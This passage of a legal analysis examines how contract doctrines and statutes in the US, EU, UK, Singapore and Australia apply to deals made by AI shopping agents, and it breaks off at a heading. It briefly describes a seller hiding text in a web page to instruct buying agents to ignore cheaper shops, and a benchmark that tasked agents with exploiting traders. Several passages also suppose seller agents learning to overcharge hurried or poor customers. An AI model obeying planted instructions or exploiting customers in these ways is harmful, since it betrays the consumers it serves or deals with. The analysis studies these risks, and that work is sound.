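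The store could try this because a clause divided each payment among all her purchases in proportion to what she owed on them. Suppose a customer owes $10 on a bed and $490 on a stereo she bought later. Only $1 of a $50 payment goes towards the bed. After nine payments, totalling $450, she still owes $1 on the bed, so the store can take both items if she misses the tenth. If her money had gone to the oldest debt first, she would have owned the bed after one payment.

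The clause created dependency because each new purchase gave the store a claim on all the earlier ones. It was also unfair, since a customer who had nearly finished paying could lose goods worth many times her remaining debt. A seller that can switch off appliances remotely could enforce the same clause without having to repossess them.

Two lower courts ruled for the store. The federal appeals court reversed them and held that a court need not enforce an unconscionable contract. It defined such a contract as one that combines an "absence of meaningful choice" for one party with terms unreasonably favourable to the other, and sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether these contracts met that definition. Judge Danaher dissented. He thought that people on welfare might need credit, and that shops that lent to them had to cover the risk in their prices. Epstein objects to striking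 out terms for a similar reason.

Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law that nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, contains the same doctrine. A court may strike out a clause or limit its effect. It judges the contract in its commercial setting at the time the parties made it. *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) explains that courts look for both an unfair process, such as hidden terms or no chance to negotiate, and unfair terms. Many courts now apply a sliding scale, requiring less evidence of an unfair process when the terms are worse. In *Carboni v. Arrospide* (1991), a borrower who couldn't get a loan elsewhere agreed to 200% interest on $99,000. The California court said that a rate ten times the standard one was severe enough to satisfy the test even if the process was only slightly unfair.

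Section 2-302 does not require proof of the seller's state of mind, which makes it easier to apply when the seller uses software. It is harder to apply when the other party uses an agent, because an agent can read a forty-page contract in seconds and a clause on the last page is not hidden from it. If the law treats a tenant as knowing whatever the agent read, a tenant who used a careful agent could not complain of surprise, even though one who clicked "accept" without reading could. The sliding scale reduces this problem, but courts still want some unfairness in the process. They could avoid the problem by asking whether the tenant had a real choice.

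Consumers without agents might suffer too. In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, the contracts scholar who blogs as profhoffman expects courts to start assuming that a reasonable consumer has AI help, which would penalise people who don't use it.

Outside the United States, judges ask more about what each side knew. An English claimant must prove a serious disadvantage, such as poverty, ignorance or lack of advice. The other party must also have exploited it in a morally culpable way, and the resulting deal must be oppressive. Australian courts require a "special disadvantage" that seriously affects the claimant's ability to judge their own interests. The stronger party must have known of it or, on some authorities, had reason to know. If the claimant proves this, the stronger party must show that the deal was fair. In 2013 Australia's High Court also required a "predatory state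 of mind", but later cases have left it unclear whether claimants must prove this. Singapore's courts require the claimant to have had a physical, mental or emotional infirmity.

Cheong and Zou propose adapting these rules to software that its own operators can't explain. Courts would ask whether the business should have known that its system would make it hard for a whole class of customers to protect themselves. This is sensible, because a shop that makes a million automated sales will never know its customers individually. Cheong and Zou also suggest that dealing with such software may itself put a customer at a special disadvantage. That is harder to accept. Nearly every customer would qualify, and Australian judges insisted on the word "special" because a difference in bargaining power isn't enough.

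### Two trading programs and a price 250 times too high

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when one program trades with another. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also did about 98% of the market-making on it, placing the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed these offers. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin.

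Six days later, hardly any offers were left. Quoine's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as no longer having enough collateral, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each whenever there were too few other offers to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

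Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although completed orders were irreversible under its own terms. B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid for unilateral mistake. In Singapore, this doctrine can release a party that was mistaken about a term of the contract, but only if the other party actually knew of the mistake. Judges can also grant relief on grounds of fairness if the other party should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably.

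Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim. They said that the buyers had misunderstood how the exchange would work, not that they were mistaken about a term. They also found that B2C2 lacked the necessary knowledge. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the majority looked to the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and that he thought such a sale unlikely. Boonen emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown the morning after the trades, but the majority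 held that what he realised by then came too late to count.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He thought the answer was obvious, because even Boonen had recognised an error at once. He objected that the majority's approach ignored the state of the market when the trades took place.

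The programmer test works fairly well when a person has typed in the price, but badly when a learning model chooses the offer. Suppose the seller in (c) trained its agent to maximise profit, and the agent learned to charge $900 for a $500 fridge when customers ask for same-day delivery, because they will often pay it. No programmer chose that figure or thought about those customers. The programmers knew only that the agent would search for profitable prices, as programmers of any pricing program do. A tenant would almost certainly fail to prove the knowledge that the majority required, and the seller's position is stronger when its programmers know less about what their model does.

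The important distinction is whether a person chose the rule that produced the price. Cheong and Zou instead attribute the difficulty to non-deterministic systems, which can give different answers to the same input. But a developer can usually remove most of the randomness from a language model, and it would then count as deterministic by the court's definition, although nobody had decided what it should offer.

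Two features of the judgment make it somewhat harder for sellers to avoid being treated as knowing. The Singapore Court of Appeal counted what the person running the program learned before the contract was made, so a manager who saw the $900 sales and let them continue would have relevant knowledge. It also treated deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge. Mance's test doesn't depend on the programmer, so it would also apply to a learning model. But it is designed for prices that can only be errors, such as one 250 times the market rate, whereas a seller charging 1.8 times the usual price would just seem expensive.

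### Judging a system of conduct

Australian consumer law offers a way to judge software without examining the programmer's state of mind. Section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids unconscionable conduct in trade, and it can apply to a "system of conduct" even if nobody identifies a particular victim. In *Productivity Partners v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court applied the section to a college that enrolled students in online courses. After a cut-off date, the government paid the college's fees and each student owed the government the money.

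The college used to phone new students about their enrolment and, before the cut-off date, withdraw those who showed no sign of studying. These checks limited misconduct by its recruiters and kept unsuitable students from running up debts. The college knew this and removed the checks to increase its profits. The court held that the new system was unconscionable. Justice Gordon inferred from the system's design that the college intended the result, so the regulator didn't have to find an employee who had set out to harm a student.

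Cheong and Zou would apply the same reasoning to algorithms. In one of their examples, a program gives worse terms to people from poorer backgrounds because its data suggests they are less likely to challenge those terms. They argue that the company would be responsible if it had removed a safeguard, or had recognised the risk and not added one, even if no executive wanted this result.

The case for liability is strongest when the company removed a safeguard, as the college did. Suppose the fridge seller once stopped its agent from charging more than 20% above the usual price, then lifted the limit after noticing how much hurried customers would pay. A court could infer from that decision what the seller wanted. A seller that never had a limit and never examined its agent's prices is less like the college. Cheong and Zou think obvious and foreseeable harm may be enough for liability, but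 they acknowledge that a culpable state of mind still matters in the decided cases. If courts didn't accept obvious and foreseeable harm as enough, sellers would have a reason not to install safeguards they might later want to remove.

Section 21 also applies throughout the relationship, whereas an American court under section 2-302 considers only the circumstances when the parties made the contract. This matters for (b), which may look fair on the first day. The tenant's main complaint could arise in the third year, after the seller's agent has learned that customers facing a $600 exit fee will tolerate slow repairs.

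### Penalty clauses and unfair terms

Courts restrict some terms without asking about anyone's state of mind. In English law, a sum payable for breaking a contract is an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest the other party has in performance. American courts similarly ask whether the sum was reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss. Both tests apply in the same way whether a person or a program proposed the sum.

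A court could refuse to enforce the exit fee in (b). If the fridge costs the seller $450 and the tenant pays $1, the seller has $449 to recover. A $600 fee isn't wildly out of proportion to that in the first month. But if the seller recovers its costs evenly over five years, only about $90 remains after four, and the fee is still $600. A seller can avoid the English rule, however, by drafting the fee as the price of an option to leave instead of a payment for breach, and an agent that writes contracts could easily do that every time.

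The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms has no such gap. It covers terms that, contrary to good faith, cause a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. But it applies only to terms that the parties did not individually negotiate. If the tenant's agent negotiated the exit fee down from $650 to $600, the seller could argue that the directive doesn't cover it. By using an agent, the tenant would then lose a protection that a shopper who didn't negotiate keeps. The seller has to prove that the term was negotiated, and a transcript of the two agents' exchange may prove it. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 avoids this problem by covering negotiated terms too.

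The directive also exempts the price from the fairness test if it is in plain, intelligible language. Lombardi (2026), in *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts*, argues that using software to change terms based on undisclosed factors breaches this duty of clarity. The argument is persuasive for a subscription whose price will keep changing unpredictably, but much less so for (c), because "$900" is clear even if the tenant doesn't know how the seller arrived at it.

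### Which fridge contracts would survive

The likely results differ more between the proposals than between countries:

| Test | (a) $900 under threat | (b) $1 fridge, $600 exit fee | (c) $900 for a $500 fridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duress | Tenant can cancel | No help | No help |
| Undue influence | No help | Helps if the seller paid the tenant's agent | Helps if the seller paid the tenant's agent |
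| Unconscionability (US) | Probably helps | Could limit the fee | Doubtful |
| Penalty rule | No help | Could remove the fee if it is for breach | No help |
| EU unfair terms | Little help | Could remove the fee unless negotiated | No help if the price is clear |
| System of conduct (Australia) | Probably helps | Helps if the seller exploits the lock-in | Helps if the seller targets vulnerable people |

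Proposal (b) resembles *Williams* in using one purchase to hold on to a poor customer, but its terms are less harsh. The tenant gets a $500 fridge for $1 and risks losing $600, while Williams risked losing goods she had almost paid for. An American court would probably leave the contract in place and at most reduce the fee. If the contract also let the seller take back the tenant's other appliances, it would be much closer to *Williams*.

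An American precedent for (c) is *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), in which a New York court found the price of a freezer unconscionable. The buyers, who were on welfare, had agreed to pay $900, or more than $1,200 with credit charges, for a freezer worth at most $300. The fridge in (c) costs less than twice the usual price, so a court could easily decide the other way. Evidence that the seller's agent had picked out the tenant as poor or desperate would help the tenant's case, but the tenant would have to get it from the seller.

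### The cost of suing

A tenant with a good case may still lose money by bringing it. Suppose filing a claim for the $400 overcharge in (c) costs $75, and a day in court costs $120 in lost wages. If a tenant who wins recovers the $400 and the filing fee, the tenant should expect to lose money unless the chance of winning is above 41%. For a tenant with almost no savings, even a claim with better odds may be too risky.

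By contrast, if the seller overcharges 1,000 tenants by $400 each and one in a hundred sues and wins, it refunds $4,000 and keeps $396,000. The real share may be no higher than that. profhoffman cites figures showing that fewer than 1% of people whose American health insurance claims were denied in 2023 appealed.

Tests that depend on a party's state of mind are especially expensive to litigate. To win on the *Quoine* test, a tenant would need the seller's code, its internal messages and probably an expert, and small claims courts usually don't provide for exchanging that much evidence. Times Travel sued in 2014 and lost its final appeal in 2021. The penalty rule is much cheaper to use because the fee is stated in the contract.

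Unconscionability is also harder to use once an agent has paid. The store in *Williams* had to go to court to recover its goods, so the buyer could raise unconscionability as a defence. A tenant whose agent has already paid $900 must go to court to get money back, and section 2-302 lets courts refuse to enforce a contract but doesn't mention refunds. In *Jones*, the buyers had paid about $620 for the $300 freezer. The court let them keep the freezer and stop paying, but it did not order the seller to return the excess.

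AI can also make disputes cheaper. profhoffman describes a New York tenant whose landlord raised her rent days after she complained about laundry machines that had been broken for two years. She used ChatGPT to write a legal letter, and the landlord repaired the machines. But such a letter used to show that the sender had a lawyer and might sue. Once anyone can produce one, firms will wait to see who files a complaint or appears in court. profhoffman also expects firms to add stricter deadlines and paperwork, though AI should help consumers comply with them.

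Many small claims are worth pursuing only as a group. American companies often prevent group claims with contract clauses that require individual arbitration and ban class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that California could not treat such bans in consumer arbitration clauses as generally unconscionable.

A regulator can act when individuals can't. Australia's consumer authority brought *Productivity Partners*, and it could rely on evidence of the college's own system instead of hundreds of separate lawsuits. A regulator could also examine the prices that a seller's agent had charged a thousand tenants and find a pattern that no single tenant could see. profhoffman recommends better funding for regulators, simpler small claims procedures and rules that make large landlords disclose their records. Regulators will still choose which cases to bring,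 and a fine doesn't by itself give the tenant back the $400.

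## Statutes and draft laws on automated contracts

Legislators have been writing rules for contracts made by software since the 1990s. Most of these rules determine whether a contract is binding and on whom, but few limit what it may contain. A tenant who wants to escape (a), (b) or (c) therefore usually depends on consumer laws that weren't written with AI agents in mind. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would partly change that, but it isn't law yet and would protect only consumers.

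### Rules on whether a deal binds

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew of the programs' actions or saw the terms. The drafters explained that the intention a contract needs comes from people programming and using the machines. Section 14 leaves the terms to other applicable law. All four fridge proposals would therefore produce a contract in the same way, and a tenant whose agent gave in to the threat in (a) would need grounds in other law to cancel it. In New York, the only state that has not enacted the Act, the federal E-Sign Act of 2000 has much the same effect.

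Under Section 10, an individual can undo a mistake only if they promptly tell the other side, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and have had no benefit from them. This last condition means that a tenant who has already used the fridge to store food has probably lost the right.

Another part of section 10 is more useful when both sides use software. If the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one of them followed it, that party can undo a mistake that the other would have caught by following it too. Suppose the two agents agree that the tenant's agent will send the total separately and the seller's agent will check that it matches the order. If the tenant's agent orders 11 fridges but sends the total for one, and the seller's agent never checks, the tenant can undo the order. The rule covers errors like this but not bad bargains, since an agent that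 accepts a $600 exit fee can send that figure correctly.

The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) deals more directly with unexpected acts by automated systems. It has no force until a country enacts it, and countries may change it when they do. Article 7 attributes a system's act according to any procedure the parties have agreed on, and otherwise to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under Article 8, the other party can't rely on the act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

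The ether sales at 250 times the market price in *Quoine* would probably meet both conditions, but proposal (c) probably wouldn't. The tenant may not have expected to pay $900, but a seller can reasonably assume that a buyer in a hurry has accepted a high price. In (b), anyone who sells a fridge for $1 can assume the buyer expects a catch.

Article 9 preserves any national law that requires disclosure about an automated system, and article 10 prevents a party from using automation as an excuse for breaking another rule. Neither article creates a limit where national law has none. That was a sensible choice for a text meant to suit countries with very different contract laws, but enacting the Model Law would therefore do almost nothing about (a) or (b).

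### The choice that article 26 would require

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November, and it is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text and may change the proposal. They have no timetable, as Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) points out. The rules would apply 12 months after the final version enters into force. As a regulation, the act would apply directly in all 27 member states, replacing a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices that each state wrote into its own law.

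Christoph Busch, a legal scholar at the University of Osnabrück, had some influence on the rules on AI agents. According to Tamim (2025), in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, he argued in 2025 that the Digital Fairness Act risked being outdated on arrival unless it explicitly covered agents. The Commission's impact assessment cites his work.

Article 3 defines an automated system as software that can act and decide for its user, with legal effect, without needing a person to intervene. The software doesn't have to count as AI. The law firm Bristows thinks the definition could cover a simple program that reorders washing powder, according to *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a report in the Czech trade magazine CIOtrends. A system is still covered if its user approves every purchase.

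Article 26 applies to businesses that supply such systems to consumers, whether the supplier is an independent company or a shop with its own assistant. The first time consumers use the system, they must actively choose one of three settings:

- The agent asks for confirmation of every contract.
- It asks only for some contracts, using criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price.
- It never asks.

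Consumers could change the setting at any time. If the agent asks, it must first give basic information, including the price and the seller's identity. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an Irish law firm's analysis, adds that under the proposal's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), using an agent never waives consumer rights, even on the third setting. Article 26 does not cover financial services.

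A maximum price is a poor safeguard against proposal (b). A tenant who lets the agent buy anything under $400 without asking has authorised the $1 fridge, including its exit fee and five-year commitment. The tenant could add a criterion about exit fees if the provider offered one. Providers would do more good by asking about the total a user might have to pay than about today's price.

### Who can afford an agent free of conflicts

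Under Article 26(4)(b), if the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has any conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer for confirmation, even if the consumer chose never to be asked. Busch says the disclosure duty should stop buying agents from becoming "double agents". William Fry compares the clause to a human agent's duty of loyalty, rewritten as a product specification.

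An agent funded by subscriptions could buy on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to stop and ask each time it proposed a seller who pays it. But a flat subscription takes a much larger share of a poorer person's spending. If an independent agent costs $150 a year, that is 0.5% of spending for someone who buys $30,000 of goods through it and 5% for someone who buys $3,000. For the tenant with $400 in savings, it is more than a third of those savings. People with money would therefore mostly get agents that can act alone, and people without it would get free agents that keep asking.

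Each confirmation lets the tenant see the price and the conflict before paying, an opportunity that a subscriber on the third setting gives up. A few dozen extra confirmations a year take little time, although many people will soon approve them without reading, and some short-lived offers will expire while people are at work.

The greater disadvantage is in what the agent searches for. Suppose one shop sells a fridge for $480 and pays the provider a commission, while another sells the same fridge for $450 and pays nothing. The free agent proposes the first shop and discloses the commission. The subscriber's agent buys from the second. The tenant using the free agent learns about the commission but not about the $450 fridge, which article 26 doesn't appear to require the agent to show. At a saving of $30 each time, the subscription pays for itself after five such purchases a year, but a household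 that buys very little may never make that many.

A subscription wouldn't guarantee independence either, because a provider can charge its users and still take commissions. The law would help poorer users more if it also required the agent to show the best offer from a seller that pays no commission. Vouchers like Krier's could cover an independent agent's fee, and consumer organisations could run such agents themselves.

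How many agents the clause affects depends on two drafting questions. The first is whether a commission paid only after a completed sale is a payment "for proposing" the contract, which Bristows thinks is unclear. If it isn't, that half of the clause might not cover the most common form of commission, though a provider that earns money only when the user buys has an obvious conflict of interest anyway. The second, also unclear, is whether a shop's own assistant always has a conflict when it proposes the shop's goods. William Fry thinks the recitals suggest it does. If so, a shop's assistant could never buy from the shop's own catalogue without asking. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which buys when an item falls to a set price, would then need a confirmation for each purchase of Amazon's own goods in the EU.

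### When both sides use software

Article 27 would remove some duties from sellers when both the consumer and the seller use automated systems to make a contract. The seller could give the required information in a machine-readable format and would no longer need the order button that warns the buyer about paying. The consumer would get an understandable confirmation afterwards.

Dropping the button makes sense, because a warning label is no use to a program. But the tenant might first learn about the exit fee from the confirmation. The tenant would then rely on the right the EU already gives people who buy online to withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. If that right covers the whole of (b), the tenant can return the fridge and leave the service contract without paying $600, but might have to pay for the repairs already done. It is also the best EU remedy for (c), because the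 tenant needn't prove that $900 was unfair.

The right is less useful to someone with little cash. The tenant may have to pay to return a heavy fridge, and the seller can hold the refund until the tenant has sent the fridge back. The tenant also needs a way to keep food cold in the meantime. The right doesn't cover some purchases, including custom-made goods and hotel rooms for fixed dates, so it wouldn't help the traveller whose agent booked a hotel in the wrong Paris.

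The proposal gives agents no general right to use sellers' websites. Article 26 would stop a shop from forcing consumers to use an agent, but the shop could still turn agents away, which is the subject of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Even an excellent independent agent may therefore be unable to use the cheapest shop's website.

### Threats, manipulation and personalised prices

EU law already bans proposal (a) when the buyer is a consumer. The 2005 directive prohibits aggressive practices, meaning harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. One factor it lists is a threat to do something illegal, such as the seller's threat. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) confirms that the new Act would keep this ban.

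Article 10 of the proposal would forbid businesses from designing or running a website or app in a way that is likely to trick or manipulate consumers, or otherwise significantly distort their buying decisions. Ten listed "dark patterns", or manipulative designs, would always count as unfair. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes several, such as false claims of scarcity, repeated requests to reconsider a decision, and designs that make it disproportionately difficult to refuse or withdraw.

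These rules protect consumers' choices, and a buying agent isn't a consumer. A seller could put hidden text in a web page to instruct visiting agents to ignore cheaper shops. William Fry says that article 10 doesn't address this, and that the Act's general rules would help only if an agent's decision counts as the consumer's own. It would be odd if it didn't, since the same decision binds the consumer to pay. Adding a sentence to extend article 10 to interfaces that manipulate a consumer's agent would resolve this.

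Proposal (c) raises the question of personalised prices. Article 13 would ban a price based on profiling if it is reasonably likely to cause harm and the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that the buyer is a minor or vulnerable. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), vulnerability includes "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The post describes the ban as narrower than headlines suggest.

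Being in a hurry is a weak example of misfortune, although a tenant who needs the fridge for insulin has a better case. Poverty also fits the definition badly, because a tenant with $400 may judge correctly that $900 is too much and still have no other seller to turn to that day. Sellers also needn't collect extra data to find out whether a customer is vulnerable, so a seller whose agent predicts only how much each customer will pay, without recording why, would seldom have the required knowledge. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough on AI agents and personalised prices. The proposal seems unlikely to protect most adults well enough on prices.

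Article 34 would let a court or authority order a business to disclose how an online practice was designed and how it works, subject to protection for trade secrets. Without such an order, a tenant who suspected the seller's agent of targeting poor customers would have little chance of getting this evidence.

Since February 2025, article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI. An AI system may not distort people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm, either by using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". The recitals give extreme poverty as an example of such a situation, so this law comes closer than article 13 to protecting people because they are poor. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

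Even so, article 5 would probably not cover (c). The article concerns decisions that AI has distorted, and the tenant buys the fridge because the old one broke. Losing $400 could be significant harm to someone with $400 in savings, but the seller's agent caused it by naming a high price, not by confusing the tenant. The answer would change if the agent invented a shortage to rush the tenant.

Since November 2025, New York has generally required a business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Each violation can cost $1,000. The seller in (c) makes an extra $400 on each fridge, so omitting the notice would be unprofitable if the state caught more than 40% of cases. If the seller displays the notice, it can still charge $900.

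A person may not know what to do with such a notice, since it doesn't give the usual price. An agent could make much better use of it by asking again from a fresh session, without mentioning same-day delivery, and comparing the two prices.

Britain has no special statute for buying agents. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a report on them, with separate guidance for businesses, on 9 March 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers* (2026), consumer law applies to an AI agent's conduct in the same way as to a person's, so businesses should design and train their agents to comply. The guidance explains existing law and creates no new bans, but it matters for (a) because a seller can't avoid the rules by having software make the threat. According to *The Digital Fairness Act*, a briefing by the trade association techUK,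 the CMA can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher. Under the proposal, the European Commission could impose up to 6%, and only in cases that affect at least two-thirds of member states.

### Rules on terms and on leaving

The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, which the Digital Fairness Act would leave in place, is still the law most likely to reduce the $600 exit fee in (b). The directive lists terms that may be unfair, such as a disproportionately high payment from a consumer who breaks the contract, or a right for the seller to change the terms without a valid reason given in the contract. The restriction on changing terms could matter more to the tenant than the fee, because it limits later price rises. The EU's highest court also requires national judges to consider unfairness even if the consumer hasn't raised it, which helps tenants who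 can't afford a lawyer.

The 2005 directive is weaker here. It treats "non-contractual barriers" to leaving as a sign of an aggressive practice, so a cancellation line that nobody answers could break the law, but a fee written into the contract falls outside that wording.

The new Act would mostly make cancelling easier. Sellers would have to provide a clearly labelled way to cancel online and remind customers before a contract renews. A customer whose contract had been extended indefinitely could end it on a month's notice. Britain's similar regime will apply to subscriptions taken out from 1 January 2027 if Parliament approves the remaining legislation. These rules help people who forget to cancel, though AI agents can already handle cancellations to some extent. The rules do much less for a tenant who wants to leave in the second year of a five-year contract but can't pay the $600.

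The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, comes closest to tackling lock-in itself, though only for cloud computing and similar services. Customers, including businesses, can switch provider on no more than two months' notice, and from 12 January 2027 most providers may not charge them for switching. An AI agent that runs on its provider's servers may well count as such a service. If so, its user could take much of the stored data to a competitor, which would weaken the lock-in that Stocker and Lehr expect from an agent's memory.

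The Act's definition of switching charges leaves out early termination penalties. A provider that can no longer charge $600 for moving a customer's data might instead charge $600 for ending a five-year contract in its second year. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar warned of the same problem with loyalty rewards, that sellers banned from using one way of keeping customers are free to use another.

### What the EU would leave to national law

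Article 2 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act leaves the formation, validity and effect of contracts to the member states. If a tenant's AI agent misreads an instruction, national law will decide who bears the loss, and the answer may differ across the 27 member states. The proposal also leaves unclear how a consumer's choice under article 26 relates to EU rules on authorising payments, so a bank and a court could disagree about whether the consumer approved a purchase.

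Some national laws restrict terms or pressure more than the proposal does. Article 1143 of the French Civil Code lets a party cancel a contract if the other side abused that party's dependence on it to obtain a commitment and gained a manifestly excessive advantage. Times Travel, the agency that relied on a single airline for its business, would have had a better argument under this article than under English law. The article could also help the tenant in (b) if the seller used the exit fee to impose much higher charges later.

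In Germany, section 138 of the Civil Code makes a contract void if one side exploited the other's predicament or inexperience to obtain a conspicuously disproportionate benefit. German courts usually look for a price around twice the market value. The fridge in (c) costs 1.8 times the usual price, so the tenant's claim would probably narrowly fail. A seller's agent could exploit this threshold by charging hurried customers up to 1.9 times the market value.

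The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, has offered a more uniform approach in its model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. The rules are non-binding, but legislators can copy them. Like the UN's Model Law, they start by attributing the assistant's actions to the consumer. They also regulate the assistant's design, with duties such as disclosing conflicts of interest. Article 26 adopts much of this approach and adds the compulsory confirmation.

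### The gap between businesses

If the tenant bought the same fridge for a small café they run, with the same $400 and the same agent, most of these protections would not apply. Like the 1993 directive, the Digital Fairness Act would protect only consumers. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) notes that businesses selling only to other businesses would fall outside it. The café couldn't withdraw within 14 days, and its agent's provider could take commissions from sellers without telling the café, unless national law required otherwise.

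AI agents make it more realistic to assume that a small business knows what is in its contracts. But understanding an exit fee doesn't give the business the power to refuse it, especially if every supplier's agent asks for one.

The Data Act contains a rare EU rule on unfair terms between businesses. A term about data is not binding if one business imposed it on another and it grossly departs from good commercial practice. The Act presumes a term unfair if it stops the weaker business from ending the agreement within a reasonable time. Neither side can contract out of these rules. If the café's fridge sends temperature readings to the seller, a court could review the clause on those readings, but not the price of the fridge or the fee for leaving the service contract.

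Under the Data Act, a term counts as imposed only if the weaker business tried to negotiate it and failed. Few café owners try to negotiate, but an agent can object to every clause with almost no effort, so using one could make this protection easier to claim. Under the 1993 directive, by contrast, a consumer can lose protection if an agent negotiates a term.

Since January 2026, California's competition law has prohibited coercing another business into adopting a price recommended by a pricing algorithm that competitors share. A software supplier couldn't threaten to cut off the café for ignoring its suggested coffee prices. The law wouldn't help the café if a seller used its own software to overcharge for a fridge.

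The table gives the position in December 2026. The last column is about deals in which both principals are businesses.

| Law | Coercive | Dependency-creating | Unfair | Between businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electronic transactions act (in force in 49 states) | No limit | No limit | No limit | Applies, but sets no limits |
| UN Model Law (needs enactment) | No limit | No limit | Helps only if the other side should have known the result was unexpected | Applies |
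| EU and UK bans on unfair practices (in force) | Ban threats | Can cover obstacles to leaving, but not the fee itself | Can cover pressure that exploits a grave misfortune | No protection |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Keeps the ban on threats | Makes cancelling easier, but leaves the fee | Bans harmful personalised prices for minors and people known to be vulnerable | No protection |
| EU unfair terms directive (in force) | Little help | Can remove the fee unless negotiated | No help if the price is clear | No protection |
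| EU AI Act, article 5 (in force) | Only if the AI distorts a decision and significant harm is likely | Same condition | Same condition | Unlikely to help |
| EU Data Act (in force) | Little help | Helps with cloud services and terms about data | Covers imposed terms about data, but not the price | Applies |
| New York pricing law (in force) | No limit | No limit | Requires disclosure only | No protection |
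| French Civil Code, article 1143 (in force) | Helps if the victim depended on the other side | Helps if the stronger side later abuses the dependence | Helps only a dependent party | Applies |

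## Experiments with bargaining agents of unequal ability

Most of these laws do not regulate the price, so a person whose agent bargains badly is usually bound by the result. How much this matters depends on how much money a gap in ability shifts from one side to the other. Researchers have measured this by having better and worse agents bargain over the same goods.

### Anthropic's office market

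Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the most realistic of these experiments, in which agents traded people's own belongings. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees, gave each $100 to spend, and had Claude agents trade on their behalf. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system, and nobody could intervene.

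Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people handed over the goods afterwards. Participants filled in a survey before learning which market was real and how the four differed.

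Anthropic randomly assigned people Haiku or Opus, so it could isolate the effect of the model. People completed 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku, a large difference given that the average person in the real market took part in 5.4. The same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

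Anthropic compares these differences with the median price of $12 and finds that they are about a fifth of it. The mean price of $20.05 is a fairer comparison, because expensive items can have a large effect on an average difference. As a share of the mean price, the gap was about 12% for buyers and 13% for sellers. These figures may still be slightly too high, because Anthropic could compare prices only for completed deals, and Opus agents may have been better at finding keen buyers.

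Conditions in the office were also friendly, since the participants were volunteers who worked together, the sums were small, and no seller was out to exploit anyone. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) told some agents in a simulated resale market to exploit other traders, but the study mainly tested for deception, not skill. A shop that knew its customers had weak agents could train its own agent to profit from them, and the gap might then be larger than 12%. But most shops sell new goods at posted prices, which leaves much less room to haggle than the sale of a broken bike does.

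### Whether the losers noticed

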